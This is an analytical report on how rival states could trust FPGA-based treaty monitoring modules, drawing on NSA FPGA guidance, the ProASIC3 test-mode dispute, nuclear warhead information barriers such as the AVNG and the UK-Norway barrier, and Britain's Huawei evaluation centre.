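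Updates create further opportunities for attack. Many FPGAs can replace part of their circuit while the rest keeps running, but NSA says that most families check such changes less thoroughly than the main file. The program must either confirm that the built-in check covers all of the new data or build its own check into the application. A treaty module could avoid the problem by not allowing partial updates. Old files are also a danger, because their signatures stay valid even after the designers discover a flaw. The host could reload a flawed file that both states had signed, unless the module also checked the version number.

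FPGAs also have test pins that let engineers examine and control the chip. NSA recommends disabling them before the device goes into service, preferably by blowing internal fuses so that nobody can turn the pins back on. At LoA1, a program may leave enough access to test the board's connections. In a treaty between rivals, disabling the pins would keep the host from tampering through them, but it would also remove a convenient way for inspectors to examine a suspect module. The two sides would probably have to finish all their electrical tests together before blowing the fuses, and rely on signatures and identifiers afterwards.

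Both states could test the signature check by trying to load a valid file, one with a single altered bit and one signed with the wrong key. NSA requires similar tests in evaluations at the two higher levels. By October 2022, all the major US vendors offered built-in checks on at least one FPGA family, but NSA cautioned that the security of each method was not apparent without a detailed evaluation. JFAC can do these evaluations for American programs. A rival could do its own. It would need considerable expertise, because a chip can pass the simple tests and still have a serious flaw.

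### When the chip's own protection fails

The best-known example is Xilinx's 7-Series, a widely used group of FPGAs. *The Unpatchable Silicon*, a 2020 paper by Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar, reported a full break of the chips' configuration encryption. An attacker with access to the configuration interface could read a protected design and load an altered one that the chip would accept. The flaw was in the silicon, so Xilinx could not fix it with a software update. Owners could only restrict access to the interface or replace the chip. NSA cites the paper as a reason for caution about built-in protection.

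In 2024, a group that included the same three researchers reported a way to bypass the signature check on Xilinx's later UltraScale and UltraScale+ families. This flaw was also in the silicon, but the researchers described settings that would prevent the attack.

Restricting access may be enough for a radar on a guarded base, but it would do little for a treaty module, because the host controls the building. If the inspecting state learned of such a break after installation, it would have reason to doubt every reading since the module's last inspection.

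Either state might also discover such a flaw and keep it secret, and the host would gain most from doing so. Testing the chip could not rule this out, but the states could limit the damage. During unannounced visits, inspectors could compare the full contents of the memory with their own reference copy, so a host that had loaded a different file would have to restore the correct one before they checked. The module could also use FPGAs from two different vendors and report an error if their counts disagreed, so that the host would need a working attack on both. The treaty could give either state the right to demand new chips as soon as anyone published a flaw, without having to prove that the other side had exploited it.

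## Evaluating a vendor's chip family for built-in flaws

An FPGA can pass every check described so far and still contain a flaw from the vendor's design. In TD 8, an adversary plants a malicious function or a weakness while the vendor is designing the chip family. According to NSA, the adversary might break into a network or use an insider at the vendor or one of its subcontractors. The factory then manufactures the flaw as part of the design.

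Delayering a chip and comparing it with a golden sample or the vendor's original layout cannot reveal a built-in flaw, because both contain the flaw. An evaluator has to work out what the chip does, then decide whether any of its functions should not be there. That decision can be difficult, because most chipmakers include undocumented functions for factory testing and debugging.

NSA calls the search for built-in malicious functions "near impossible" and concludes that "no practical amount of evaluation can guarantee the absence" of one. In *Security, Reliability and Backdoors* (2014), Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, estimated that two postdoctoral researchers might need a year to reverse engineer the test-port controller of one small FPGA, a job involving about 40,000 gates. At that rate, a chip with 40 million gates would take 2,000 person-years.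 Better software should reduce the labor, but someone would still have to recognize the malicious part.

### What JFAC does instead

NSA's only countermeasure to TD 8 is for the program to ask JFAC for help. JFAC may already have findings on the chip family. Otherwise, it tells the program what steps to take and may ask the program to do some of the evaluation. JFAC may also examine the family for malicious behavior and ordinary weaknesses.

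JFAC also evaluates widely used families without waiting for a request. To set priorities, it asks programs at every level of assurance which FPGAs they use. Programs use the form in NSA's LoA3 guide to report their name (for example, the F-35 fighter or M1 tank) and the number of systems they plan to build. They also list each FPGA's part number, seller, purchase date and role, and the version of the design software. JFAC uses the answers to identify the families of greatest interest to the department and those that could expose several programs at once.

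The completed forms would be very useful to an enemy because they show which weapons depend on which chips. JFAC therefore has good reason to accept the forms and release its findings at several classification levels. A treaty would not need such a survey, because the two states would be interested in only one or two chip families and could concentrate on those.

Under NSA's rules, a program can reach LoA3 even though nobody can rule out TD 8. This may be reasonable for an American program manager, who knows that JFAC's experts want the weapon to work. A rival state would not have that confidence in JFAC's motives.

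### The published evaluation of embedded FPGAs

Only one of the 14 reports on NSA's guidance page evaluates commercial products. The report, published there in December 2023, covers embedded FPGAs, which are blocks of reprogrammable logic inside an ASIC. An accredited factory can make such a chip. If no accredited factory is available, a program can use an ordinary commercial one and load the sensitive part of the design into the block after delivery, so the factory never receives it.

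Starting in 2020, NSA studied products from Achronix, Flex Logix, Menta and QuickLogic in five phases, named Rocky I to Rocky V. The team first examined the companies and their products, then used the vendors' software to create custom blocks and checked the resulting files. It loaded designs into test hardware and assessed the security of embedded FPGAs. Finally, it put one vendor's block into an ASIC, had a Trusted Foundry manufacture it and evaluated the chips.

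Most of the criteria were practical. The team checked whether the files followed the standard formats, agreed about the block's pins and worked correctly in simulation. It also judged the vendors' documentation, software and technical support. Multiple files from two vendors needed correction, and timing analysis was the hardest part. But the team found no problem serious enough to prevent a successful chip and declared the products ready for defense use.

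The security results were weaker. None of the products could encrypt or authenticate its configuration file, so the ASIC's designer would have to add those functions. The vendors used protected download sites but did not encrypt the files themselves, and they sent login details in unencrypted email. One vendor's software had a vulnerability rated "severe" in a public database.

NSA also warned that embedded FPGAs are easier to target than ordinary ones. Each embedded block is custom-made, so a saboteur could alter the block made for a particular program. NSA advises customers to tell the vendor no more than necessary. Limiting what the vendor knows would be difficult for a treaty module, because a vendor would probably recognize a joint order from two rival governments.

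The evaluation is a limited model for TD 8 because the public summary describes no search for planted functions. Readers can request the five underlying reports from NSA by email, but three contain vendors' proprietary information. A treaty partner could learn from the summary that the products work and that their delivery needs better protection, but not whether any layout contains a Trojan.

Some vendors provide a "black box" layout, in which the customer sees only an outline and the manufacturer fills in the details later. NSA advises against this because it can hide violations of the manufacturing rules. Two rival states would have a stronger reason to insist on the full layout, since neither could examine a circuit the vendor withheld.

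### The hidden access function in the ProASIC3

The ProASIC3 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a hidden function is sabotage. Actel, later part of Microsemi, designed this FPGA in 2002 and launched it in 2005. The chip keeps its configuration in permanent internal memory. Actel advertised that nobody could read the configuration back through the test port "or any other method".

In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012), Skorobogatov and Woods reported finding undocumented commands in the chip's test port. They studied the chip's power consumption as it responded. Some functions required a secret 128-bit key, which they extracted in about a day. They could then read the configuration and change protected memory. They found the same access function in related products, including the Igloo, Fusion and SmartFusion families.

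The researchers called the function a back door and argued that Actel had inserted it deliberately. Their main evidence was traces of it in Actel's design software.

Microsemi replied that the key was meant to open a facility for factory testing and failure analysis. According to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company said it disabled this facility in all the chips it shipped, and that nobody could access it on a programmed chip without the customer's passcode. It denied that any "designed feature" would let someone bypass the user's security. Microsemi also said it could not confirm the attack without access to the researchers' equipment.

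The researchers responded that the passcode protected the function only if the customer set a special fuse, which Actel did not tell customers about. They also said they could extract the passcode within hours, according to Computerwoche, and that their patent already described the technique.

The two sides later came somewhat closer. Skorobogatov wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi had confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. In his 2014 talk, he explained that the key opened a test and debug mode but did not automatically give access to the design. The researchers also had to work out how to use the chip's control registers. They had found no mention in Actel's tools or documentation of reading back the design. He also said that all the related families shared one secret master key, so extracting it from one chip would help an attacker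 with many others.

The existence of a hidden test mode is therefore fairly well established. The evidence that the researchers read the configuration is also strong. Errata Security (2012), a security company's blog that criticized both sides, complained that Microsemi had ignored this central point. The evidence of malice is much weaker. Manufacturers need to examine faulty chips, and Actel's engineers could have built the test mode for that purpose while its marketers overstated the chip's security.

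Even less evidence supports the rumor that China planted the function. The rumor spread after an early draft of the paper became public by accident in May 2012. Skorobogatov said that the researchers had never accused China, though their earlier letter to government officials had described an American chip "manufactured in China" with a back door "inserted by the manufacturer". SecurityWeek's headline *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip* added to the confusion by calling Microsemi, an American company, Chinese.

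For a treaty module, why the designer included a function would matter less than what it allows. A test mode added in good faith would be as dangerous as a Trojan if it let the host alter the configuration. The two states should therefore reject a chip with such a function unless they can confirm for themselves that it is permanently disabled. A chip's long commercial record should not reassure them much, since the ProASIC3 had been on sale for about seven years before the researchers published their findings.

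### Why a rival could not rely on JFAC's verdict

If JFAC found a flaw and told China how to trigger it, Chinese engineers could buy the same chip and confirm the flaw themselves, without having to trust JFAC. But if JFAC reported that it had found nothing, they would have no result to reproduce, and they would not know how thoroughly JFAC had looked or whether it had found a useful flaw and kept it secret. China would take that last possibility seriously because NSA also collects foreign intelligence. The United States would have the same doubts about a clean report from a Chinese government laboratory.

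A state might keep a flaw secret even if it had no wish to cheat or spy. Suppose JFAC found a flaw in a chip family that the United States also used in missiles. Telling China would reveal a weakness in the missiles, and replacing their chips could take years. American officials might say nothing, or reject the chip without explaining why. Choosing a chip that neither side uses in weapons would help avoid this problem. An ASIC with an embedded FPGA would be a candidate, though the vendor may have sold related blocks to defense programs.

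A state might also exaggerate its suspicions to delay the treaty or help its own chip companies, and it is easy to claim that a rival's chip has a back door. The other state should ask for a demonstration it can repeat. If the accuser refuses, the other state cannot tell whether the claim is false or the accuser is protecting its methods.

### China's suspicions of American chips

China's government has expressed much the same fear about American chips that the Pentagon has about foreign ones. In July 2025, its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that the chip could be tracked and turned off remotely, and asked Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting material. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

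The regulator based its public case on statements by Americans rather than on a laboratory finding. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts who had said that tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. These statements are reasons to examine the chip, but they do not show that it had either function. Nvidia could not easily have satisfied the regulator, however. If NSA is right about TD 8, no amount of material from a vendor can prove that a chip has no hidden function.

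Other Chinese bodies have made broader accusations. Chinascope's *China’s Security Ministry Warns of Foreign-Made Tech ‘Backdoors’* reports that the Ministry of State Security warned of back doors in foreign-made chips and urged sensitive organizations to use domestic ones. An industry association had previously called American chips unsafe without offering evidence. TechRadar's *China declares US chips unsafe, urges companies to use domestic semiconductors* suggested the likely aim was to steer buyers toward Chinese products. Such warnings can reflect both commercial motives and sincere fear, and an outsider would struggle to separate the two.

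Congress may soon give China more reason for concern. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips, to prevent smuggling to China. In July 2026, Beijing denounced US chip restrictions as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By November, lawmakers and advocates thought Congress had become more likely to tighten China's access to AI chips (The Straits Times, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, 2026).

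Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could implement the tracking measures. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized the interview, noted that Nvidia had put nothing in writing and had not responded to requests for comment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the requirements "potentially infeasible".

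Chinese evaluators would want to know whether the circuit for a location check could do anything else, such as disable the chip, even though a check that Congress openly requires is not a hidden Trojan. They would probably ask similar questions about an American FPGA in a treaty module, even if the act did not apply to it.

### Publishing evaluations and examining the chip separately

Publishing evaluations would let each state check the other's claims. The ProASIC3 dispute is a fairly good example, because the researchers published their work, so the vendor had to respond and outsiders could criticize both sides. A published evaluation of a treaty chip should include the test data and list the parts of the chip that nobody examined, so that other laboratories can repeat the tests and examine those parts.

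The main argument against publication is that it helps attackers. If the same chip is already in power stations or aircraft, publishing a flaw could endanger them for years. The evaluators could warn the vendor and major users first, but this would not repair the chips. Vendors may also refuse to cooperate if an evaluation would reveal their designs. These problems would be smaller for a new chip that the two states commissioned for the treaty, because they could reject a flawed design before anyone used it.

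Publishing the evaluation also works only if the evaluator is honest, since a state could leave out the most useful flaw it found. Each state should therefore buy chips from the same family and examine them independently. Either could reject the family without giving a reason, which would let it act on a flaw without revealing its methods. To discourage states from using rejections to cause delay, the treaty could limit how many can go unexplained.

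Separate examinations would still favor the state with the better laboratory. Suppose that a chip has one serious flaw, which the host has a 60% chance of finding and the inspecting state a 20% chance. If the two searches are independent, the chance that only the host finds it is

0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48.

If both states had a 50% chance, the figure would be 25%. The real figures could be lower, because a flaw that one laboratory can easily find is often easy for the other to find.

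Outside researchers could help the weaker state. If they had a 50% chance of finding and reporting the flaw, again independently, the chance that only the host knew about it would fall from 48% to 24%. The two states could improve the researchers' chances by giving them free chips and the full design, and by paying a reward for any flaw they demonstrate.

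## Cases where states examined electronics they distrusted

Nuclear arms control offers the closest precedents for a treaty module. Since the late 1980s, laboratories in several countries have tried to build an instrument that can measure a warhead in its owner's facility and convince a foreign inspector, without revealing how the warhead is made. They have mostly worked on how the inspector can trust a reading taken in another country's building. Britain faced a related problem when its telephone companies bought network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and it wanted to know whether the equipment was safe to have at home.

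### Certification, authentication and the information barrier

Arms control engineers use "certification" for the process by which the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe to use in its facility and leaks no secrets. They use "authentication" for the process by which the inspecting state gains confidence that the readings are true. (An FPGA's check of the signature on its configuration file is also called authentication, but it is much narrower.) *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper by Brotz, judges both by whether the equipment does everything the two sides agreed on and nothing more.

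A warhead's radiation reveals what it contains, so the host cannot let an inspector see the full measurement. An information barrier uses hardware and procedures to process the measurement and show only whether the warhead passed or failed, usually with a green or red light. Some barriers compare the measurement with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Others compare it with a template, which is a measurement of a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

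In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Princeton physicist Alexander Glaser said that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design a machine that "always gives you a green light". The inspector can't tell from the light alone whether the result is plausible.

Buying a machine from a neutral manufacturer is a limited safeguard. Brotz counts equipment as host-provided if the host was the last party to have sole control of it, even if it came off the shelf. By this rule, an FPGA that two states had bought and tested together would become host-provided if the host then had sole control of it for even one night.

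Under New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors who wanted to bring their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could partly take it apart in an eight-hour examination, with inspectors present, and stored it between uses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the inspectors' main check was whether the neutron detectors responded to a test source. Inspectors did little or no testing for tampering with the counter's software. The two governments could accept this partly because the equipment only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. A device that measured real warheads would need much stricter checks.

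### The Russian-built AVNG

The AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays) was the most ambitious attempt by two rivals to build such a device together. It grew out of the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002 on ways to verify plutonium from weapons. All three took part in the initial design, according to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019). The United States then paid for the machine, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it.

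The AVNG filled a shielded room. It checked whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium had the low share of plutonium-240 typical of weapons material, and whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it.

The United States and Russia wrote the specifications together and bought many of the parts commercially. *Progress of the AVNG System* (Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005) names the manufacturers of the detectors and even some individual chips. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, was to export the measuring equipment to Sarov, so Russia had to certify foreign instruments as well as its own work.

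VNIIEF first tried building the control electronics from individual components. With more than a hundred signal lines, the result was unreliable, so the engineers switched to ready-made commercial modules, each with one clear function (Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, 2010, *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*). The modules were also easier for an inspector to understand. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) suggests that an inspecting state could pick some modules at random for examination, but does not report that the Americans did this.

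The AVNG had two modes. In secure mode it showed only the colored lights. In open mode, for unclassified plutonium, a monitor also showed the detailed measurements. Two grooves in the container marked the contents as unclassified. Because the grooves also revealed when the machine was being tested, it could have been rigged to measure correctly only during tests. The designers therefore used two computers. Only the control computer received the signal from the groove sensors, and it could not send information to the measurement computer, which performed the same steps on every container.

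In June 2009, VNIIEF demonstrated the machine over three days. The American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, with a telephone line to the operators. Each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's measurements. To check that the video was genuine, the observers gave the operators an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording. They also phoned in requests, such as asking the operators to smile and wave at the camera.

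The Russians had made four plutonium samples for the tests. A second Russian institute measured them and sealed them in their containers, and American specialists checked its data. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG System Demonstration*, report that the lights were correct every time. For example, a 3.5-kilogram sample of weapons-type plutonium passed all three tests, while a 1-kilogram sample failed on mass. The operators also filled in the groove on a container so that the machine would treat a known sample as secret. The paper's list of measurements does not include the fourth sample, which would have been the hardest to classify because it had almost exactly 2 kilograms of plutonium and an isotope ratio at the limit.

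These precautions gave the observers good evidence that the video was real and that the machine could measure plutonium, but much less evidence about what was inside it. Separating the two computers would protect against a rigged machine only if VNIIEF had built it as the drawings showed, and the observers were in another room. Even a close inspection might not have ruled out cheating, because a Trojan in the measurement computer could have waited for some other signal.

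Luke, a Livermore physicist, conceded in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (2010) that authentication in the AVNG project had rested mainly on joint measurements of known plutonium and that this was not ideal. He still concluded that adversaries could design a measurement system together, though it took a great deal of work. The specialists met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly calls. The project took so long that many of them left before the end.

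The roles were reversed in an earlier American demonstration, where a Russian delegation chose a plutonium sample for a second measurement and could then approach the equipment and question the engineers, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*. Visitors standing beside a machine can compare it with its drawings, but they cannot see inside the chips.

### Hidden switches and parts from the open market

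Another Russian weapons laboratory, VNIITF, worked with Sandia on the chips themselves. The main concern in *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) is the "hidden switch", anything that could selectively affect the result of a measurement. To be useful, a switch needs hidden hardware or software and a channel through which somebody can activate it. The designers could therefore look for the switch or try to block the channel, for example with a metal housing that keeps out radio signals.

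They were confident about finding switches in well-documented software, which an examiner can follow down to individual processor instructions, but not in hardware, because a chip's documents do not show what is in the silicon. Their main answer was to buy ordinary parts on the open market from different manufacturers, so that a saboteur would have trouble knowing which parts to alter. They also proposed two-layer circuit boards, on which an inspector can see every connection without an X-ray.

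NSA relies on the same idea when it argues that a factory making general-purpose FPGAs cannot single out one weapons program. But Kryukov and colleagues wanted chips with a standard test port so that inspectors could check the modules without damaging them, while NSA recommends disabling the port before the device goes into service. The ProASIC3's hidden test commands show why NSA is cautious. An inspecting state might accept the risk of an enabled port during a short visit, when its own people are watching it, but not during years of unattended operation.

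The designers also considered building their processor from programmable logic. They thought it would be more transparent and easier to authenticate than the alternatives, because engineers could publish the hardware design in the same way as the software. But they preferred digital signal processors, which are ready-made chips for numerical work, because developing a processor in programmable logic would take too long.

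### The UK-Norway barrier

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007, the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The partners produced a joint design, from which Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) built one prototype and two Norwegian institutes built another. Each prototype consisted of a radiation detector and a battery-powered box made from standard commercial parts. The partners first used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium because Norway could not lawfully learn weapons secrets.

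The inspector could ask the host to swap any module for another copy before a measurement and then examine the one removed. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) adds that the inspector could examine every module after the measurement except the data processing module. That module had handled the secret measurement, and it had the most influence over the light.

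Swapping modules beforehand partly solves this problem. Suppose the host brings two processing modules, and the inspector chooses one to use and one to take home. The inspector has an even chance of taking home a rigged module if the host rigged one, and is certain to if the host rigged both. Geelhood (2001), writing on equipment design for authentication, had already recommended random selection and private testing of duplicates. Chips are harder to check this way than circuit boards, because the inspector might take home the rigged module and not recognize the Trojan.

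The partners tried the barrier in a 2009 exercise at a mock weapons facility in Norway. Norway played the nuclear power and supplied the equipment, which the British inspectors did not authenticate. A 2010 exercise at an AWE site reversed the roles. The Norwegian inspectors received no plans of the building and could not learn how the weapon containers were made. They never settled on an inspection strategy because they could not rule out that the host would manipulate what the detector measured, which even a perfect chip would not have prevented.

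The engineers later extended the barrier to plutonium and tested it in 2012 at Dounreay, a Scottish nuclear site, with European inspectors present. They also wrote the software in both the programming language Ada and assembly language to find out which version was easier to authenticate. Assembly language is much closer to the processor's own instructions. Ada is easier to read, but examiners must also trust the compiler that translates it, much as a reviewer of HDL must trust the FPGA vendor's software. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, still described the barrier as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

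Britain and Norway are also allies. Their project shows how two governments can share a design and its parts, but neither had much reason to sabotage it.

### FPGAs in treaty equipment

Several information barriers have used FPGAs. The table lists a selection from *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019). CIVET was one of the earliest barriers, and NG-TRIS is a later version of a Sandia system that compares warheads with a template.

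| System | Built by | Processor | Clock speed | FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory | Intel 186 | 6–25 MHz | Yes |
| NG-TRIS | Sandia | AMD 586 | 133 MHz | Yes |
| UK-Norway barrier | AWE and Norwegian institutes | ATmega2560 | 16 MHz | None listed |
| IBX | Princeton | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Yes |
| IBX II | Princeton | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | None |

In Sandia's system, the FPGA handles the raw data, sorting the detector's pulses by energy, so a Trojan there could falsify everything the processor does afterwards. Princeton's IBX used a cheap commercial board, the Red Pitaya, with open-source software and FPGA modules. But the configuration file, the processor and the board's circuit were proprietary, so an inspector could read the source code without knowing exactly what the hardware did.

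*Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (2016), by Brotz, Hymel and colleagues at Sandia in the US and AWE in the UK, compares ASICs, FPGAs and general-purpose processors by cost and extraneous functionality. Extraneous functions matter because an inspector has to show that the host cannot use them to cheat. *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), a joint report by the same two laboratories, starts from the observation that one side generally begins with more confidence in a piece of equipment, and the other has to build up to the same level.

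Brotz's later paper describes how examiners can come to trust a finished configuration file one step at a time. They first compare the HDL with the agreed requirements, then the netlist with the HDL, and finally the configuration file with the netlist. Each result they accept becomes the reference for the next step. Once they trust the file, they can check later copies against it bit by bit, which is much easier than working out what a circuit does.

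Brotz's procedure closely resembles NSA's sequence of code review, equivalence checking and hash comparison, but he designed it for two parties who do not trust each other. In 2019 he warned that many of the tools for comparing functions were still research projects or did not exist. According to NSA's guidance, commercial tools had begun to fill part of that gap by 2023.

Brotz also proposed measuring how often each comparison method misses a deliberate change. One organization would alter some designs, and another would try to find the alterations without knowing which designs contained them. The red-team trial on chip images worked similarly. Two rival states could run such a trial before agreeing on any treaty.

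Sandia National Laboratories has also patented a way to check a running FPGA without reading out its configuration (*Field programmable gate array bitstream verification*, 2019). Engineers add a small verifier circuit to the configuration file. The circuit and an outside device each generate a sequence from a shared key, and the sequences match as long as the FPGA is running the approved configuration. The patent's abstract does not mention treaties, but such a check could be useful between inspections. Both states would first need to confirm that a cheating host could not change the rest of the design while keeping the verifier circuit.

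### Princeton's Apple II

Kütt and Glaser concluded that nearly all earlier barriers had become too complicated to trust. A barrier had to satisfy both the host, which would let it measure real warheads, and the inspector, who might want to examine it afterwards. None had done so in thirty years. They therefore built the IBX II from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s.

Its processor, the 6502, has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Such a simple chip leaves little room for a hidden program. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, worked out its complete circuit and built replicas of it. According to Kütt and Glaser, the chip's age also protects against tampering, since nobody in the 1970s would have planted a flaw to defeat a kind of warhead inspection that did not yet exist.

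The researchers added two circuit boards of their own design, one to power a commercial radiation detector and one to digitize its pulses. The computer records 262,144 pulses, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into twelve energy ranges. It then compares the count in each range, M, with the count in the template, T:

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

A small total means the two objects look alike. If the template has 10,000 counts in one range and the new measurement has 10,100, that range adds 1 to the total. With 11,000 counts it would add 100, enough by itself to reach the researchers' provisional limit for failure. The computer clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little cesium added, in 150 measurements of each.

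The age argument applies only if the chips are as old as they appear. Another company still makes the 6502, and a host could put a modern chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for such substitutions with high-resolution X-rays or by confirming the age of the parts. When they published, they had not done this, nor had they measured a real warhead. The added boards also contained newer components, including a sealed high-voltage supply, though they thought simpler parts could easily replace it.

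The same argument applies to some ordinary FPGAs. If the two states bought chips made ten years before anyone proposed an AI treaty, a saboteur could hardly have designed a Trojan to falsify the treaty's measurements. The chips might still contain a general weakness, such as a test mode that lets someone replace the configuration. Researchers have had longer to find flaws in old chips than in new ones, but a cheating host could also use what they found.

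### Whether anyone can prove a chip is clean

No accepted method can prove an electronic system free of vulnerabilities, according to a widely repeated statement from *Physical Cryptographic Verification of Nuclear Warheads*, a 2016 *PNAS* paper by Scott Kemp, Areg Danagoulian, Ruaridh Macdonald and Jayson Vavrek of MIT. They used it to argue for protecting warhead secrets physically, without relying on electronics.

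In their method, a beam of high-energy photons passes through the warhead, which absorbs some of them at energies characteristic of its materials. The rest hit a foil containing a mixture of isotopes that only the host knows. The foil gives off radiation that depends on both the warhead and the mixture, so the inspector can see the full measurement but cannot work out what the warhead contains. If a reference warhead and another warhead produce the same result with the same foil, they very probably match.

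The statement is about proof and leaves open whether tests are useful. An equivalence checker can prove that two circuit descriptions behave alike, but this does not rule out other ways for a physical chip to fail. NSA takes much the same position on flaws in an FPGA vendor's design. A treaty that required proof would therefore have to avoid complex electronics, but one that required only a high chance of catching a cheat could use them.

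Avoiding electronics brings other difficulties. Glaser and two colleagues had earlier proposed that the host preload a detector with the inverse of the expected image, so that a genuine warhead would produce a uniform image. A Sandia review, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues' *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, found that the inspector would still need a reference warhead known to be genuine, because otherwise the objects could all match because they were all equally fake. The reviewers most liked that the inspector chooses at the last minute which object goes with which preloaded instrument, a feature that does not depend on the detector. If a host presented two different objects, each with its own matching instrument, there would be only a 50% chance that the inspector paired them as the host intended.

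Later work has mostly accepted the 2016 statement and tried to limit its consequences. Glaser reported in *Hardware Security at the Limit* (2018) that no widely accepted system had emerged. Vavrek, one of the original four authors, still called authentication an open problem in 2024.

Vavrek and his new colleagues proposed looking for evidence of tampering instead of proof that there was none. Before the host receives a device, the inspector feeds it a secret series of random settings, including false dates and odd voltages, and records the results. The inspector repeats the series when the device comes back. The researchers tested this on a radiation detector with software that duplicated 10% of the readings during a scheduled inspection, which would let a host remove a tenth of a warhead's nuclear material unnoticed. The random settings included the inspection date, so the results revealed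 the tampering.

The test covers hardware, software and settings together, but it detects a Trojan only if the random series triggers it. It could easily find a Trojan triggered on a certain afternoon, but would almost never find one triggered by a particular 64-bit value. Like comparison with a golden sample, it also requires a Trojan-free device to start from.

### Britain's examination of Huawei

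Britain's case is a better guide to certification than to authentication. The equipment was in Britain, and the government worried that a foreign supplier, or the state behind it, might spy through it or shut it down. A host would have similar worries about a treaty module that the inspecting state supplied.

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Huawei owned it and paid its staff, but the staff held high-level British security clearances and examined the company's source code and products for the government. In 2013, a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was more or less policing itself. After an official review, the staff stayed on Huawei's payroll, partly because this gave them easier access to the company's code and engineers. However, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, gained a leading role in choosing the center's senior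 staff.

From 2014, an oversight board supervised the center and published annual reports. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the members included officials and representatives of telephone companies. Outside auditors checked that the center was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

The reviewers had trouble showing that the source code they read was the code running in British networks. To do so, they needed to build the software themselves and get the same file that Huawei shipped, but Huawei's build process was too complicated and poorly controlled for them to do this reliably. The board cited the problem in 2018 when it said it could give only "limited assurance" about the risks to national security. Huawei could not solve the problem quickly, even though it had a strong commercial reason to.

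The 2019 report was harsher. In the software of one mobile base station, the reviewers found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. Some were old enough to have publicly known flaws. The board found serious, systematic defects in Huawei's engineering and had little confidence in the company's plan to fix them. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects.

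Huawei learned from this conclusion what to repair, and British telephone companies learned that any capable attacker, Chinese or not, might get in. The conclusion did not rule out a deliberate back door in the equipment. Bad code makes such a back door harder to find, because an intentional flaw can look just like the many accidental ones.

In July 2020, the British government banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered its removal from 5G networks by 2027. The immediate cause was American sanctions that cut Huawei off from chips made with US technology. Huawei would have had to redesign its products around other chips, and the National Cyber Security Centre doubted that it could assess the new versions properly. Britain had been evaluating Huawei's equipment for ten years, and that work depended on a supply chain that a third country could disrupt.

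### Access and evidence compared with JFAC practice

The Huawei center's staffing resembles JFAC's, because Britain relied on people it had vetted. The main difference is that Huawei paid them and had a seat on the board that supervised them. Huawei accepted the arrangement because it wanted to sell in Britain, and Britain could refuse to buy. Two states under a treaty would not have this commercial relationship, but each could make its own compliance depend on access.

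Huawei also had to show its source code to people with close ties to a foreign intelligence service, which might have exploited any flaws they found. The Chinese government would take a similar risk if it gave JFAC the design of a Chinese FPGA. Unlike Huawei, it could demand to examine an American design in return.

The two sides in the Huawei case could often agree on the evidence for a defect, because reviewers could point to the line of code that contained it. It was much harder to agree that defects were absent. AVNG's participants agreed to use correct readings from known plutonium as evidence, but by JFAC's standards these readings were weak protection against a Trojan. Nothing in the published accounts of the AVNG demonstration suggests that anyone opened a chip, a step NSA requires for FPGAs at LoA2 and above.

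Testing with known samples would still be useful for an AI treaty. Both states could send agreed test traffic through the module and check its count without a chip laboratory. As with the AVNG, the module should have no way to distinguish a test from normal operation. This might be easier with network traffic than with plutonium, because the inspecting state could mix tests into the ordinary traffic at times unknown to the host, if the host let it connect its own equipment.

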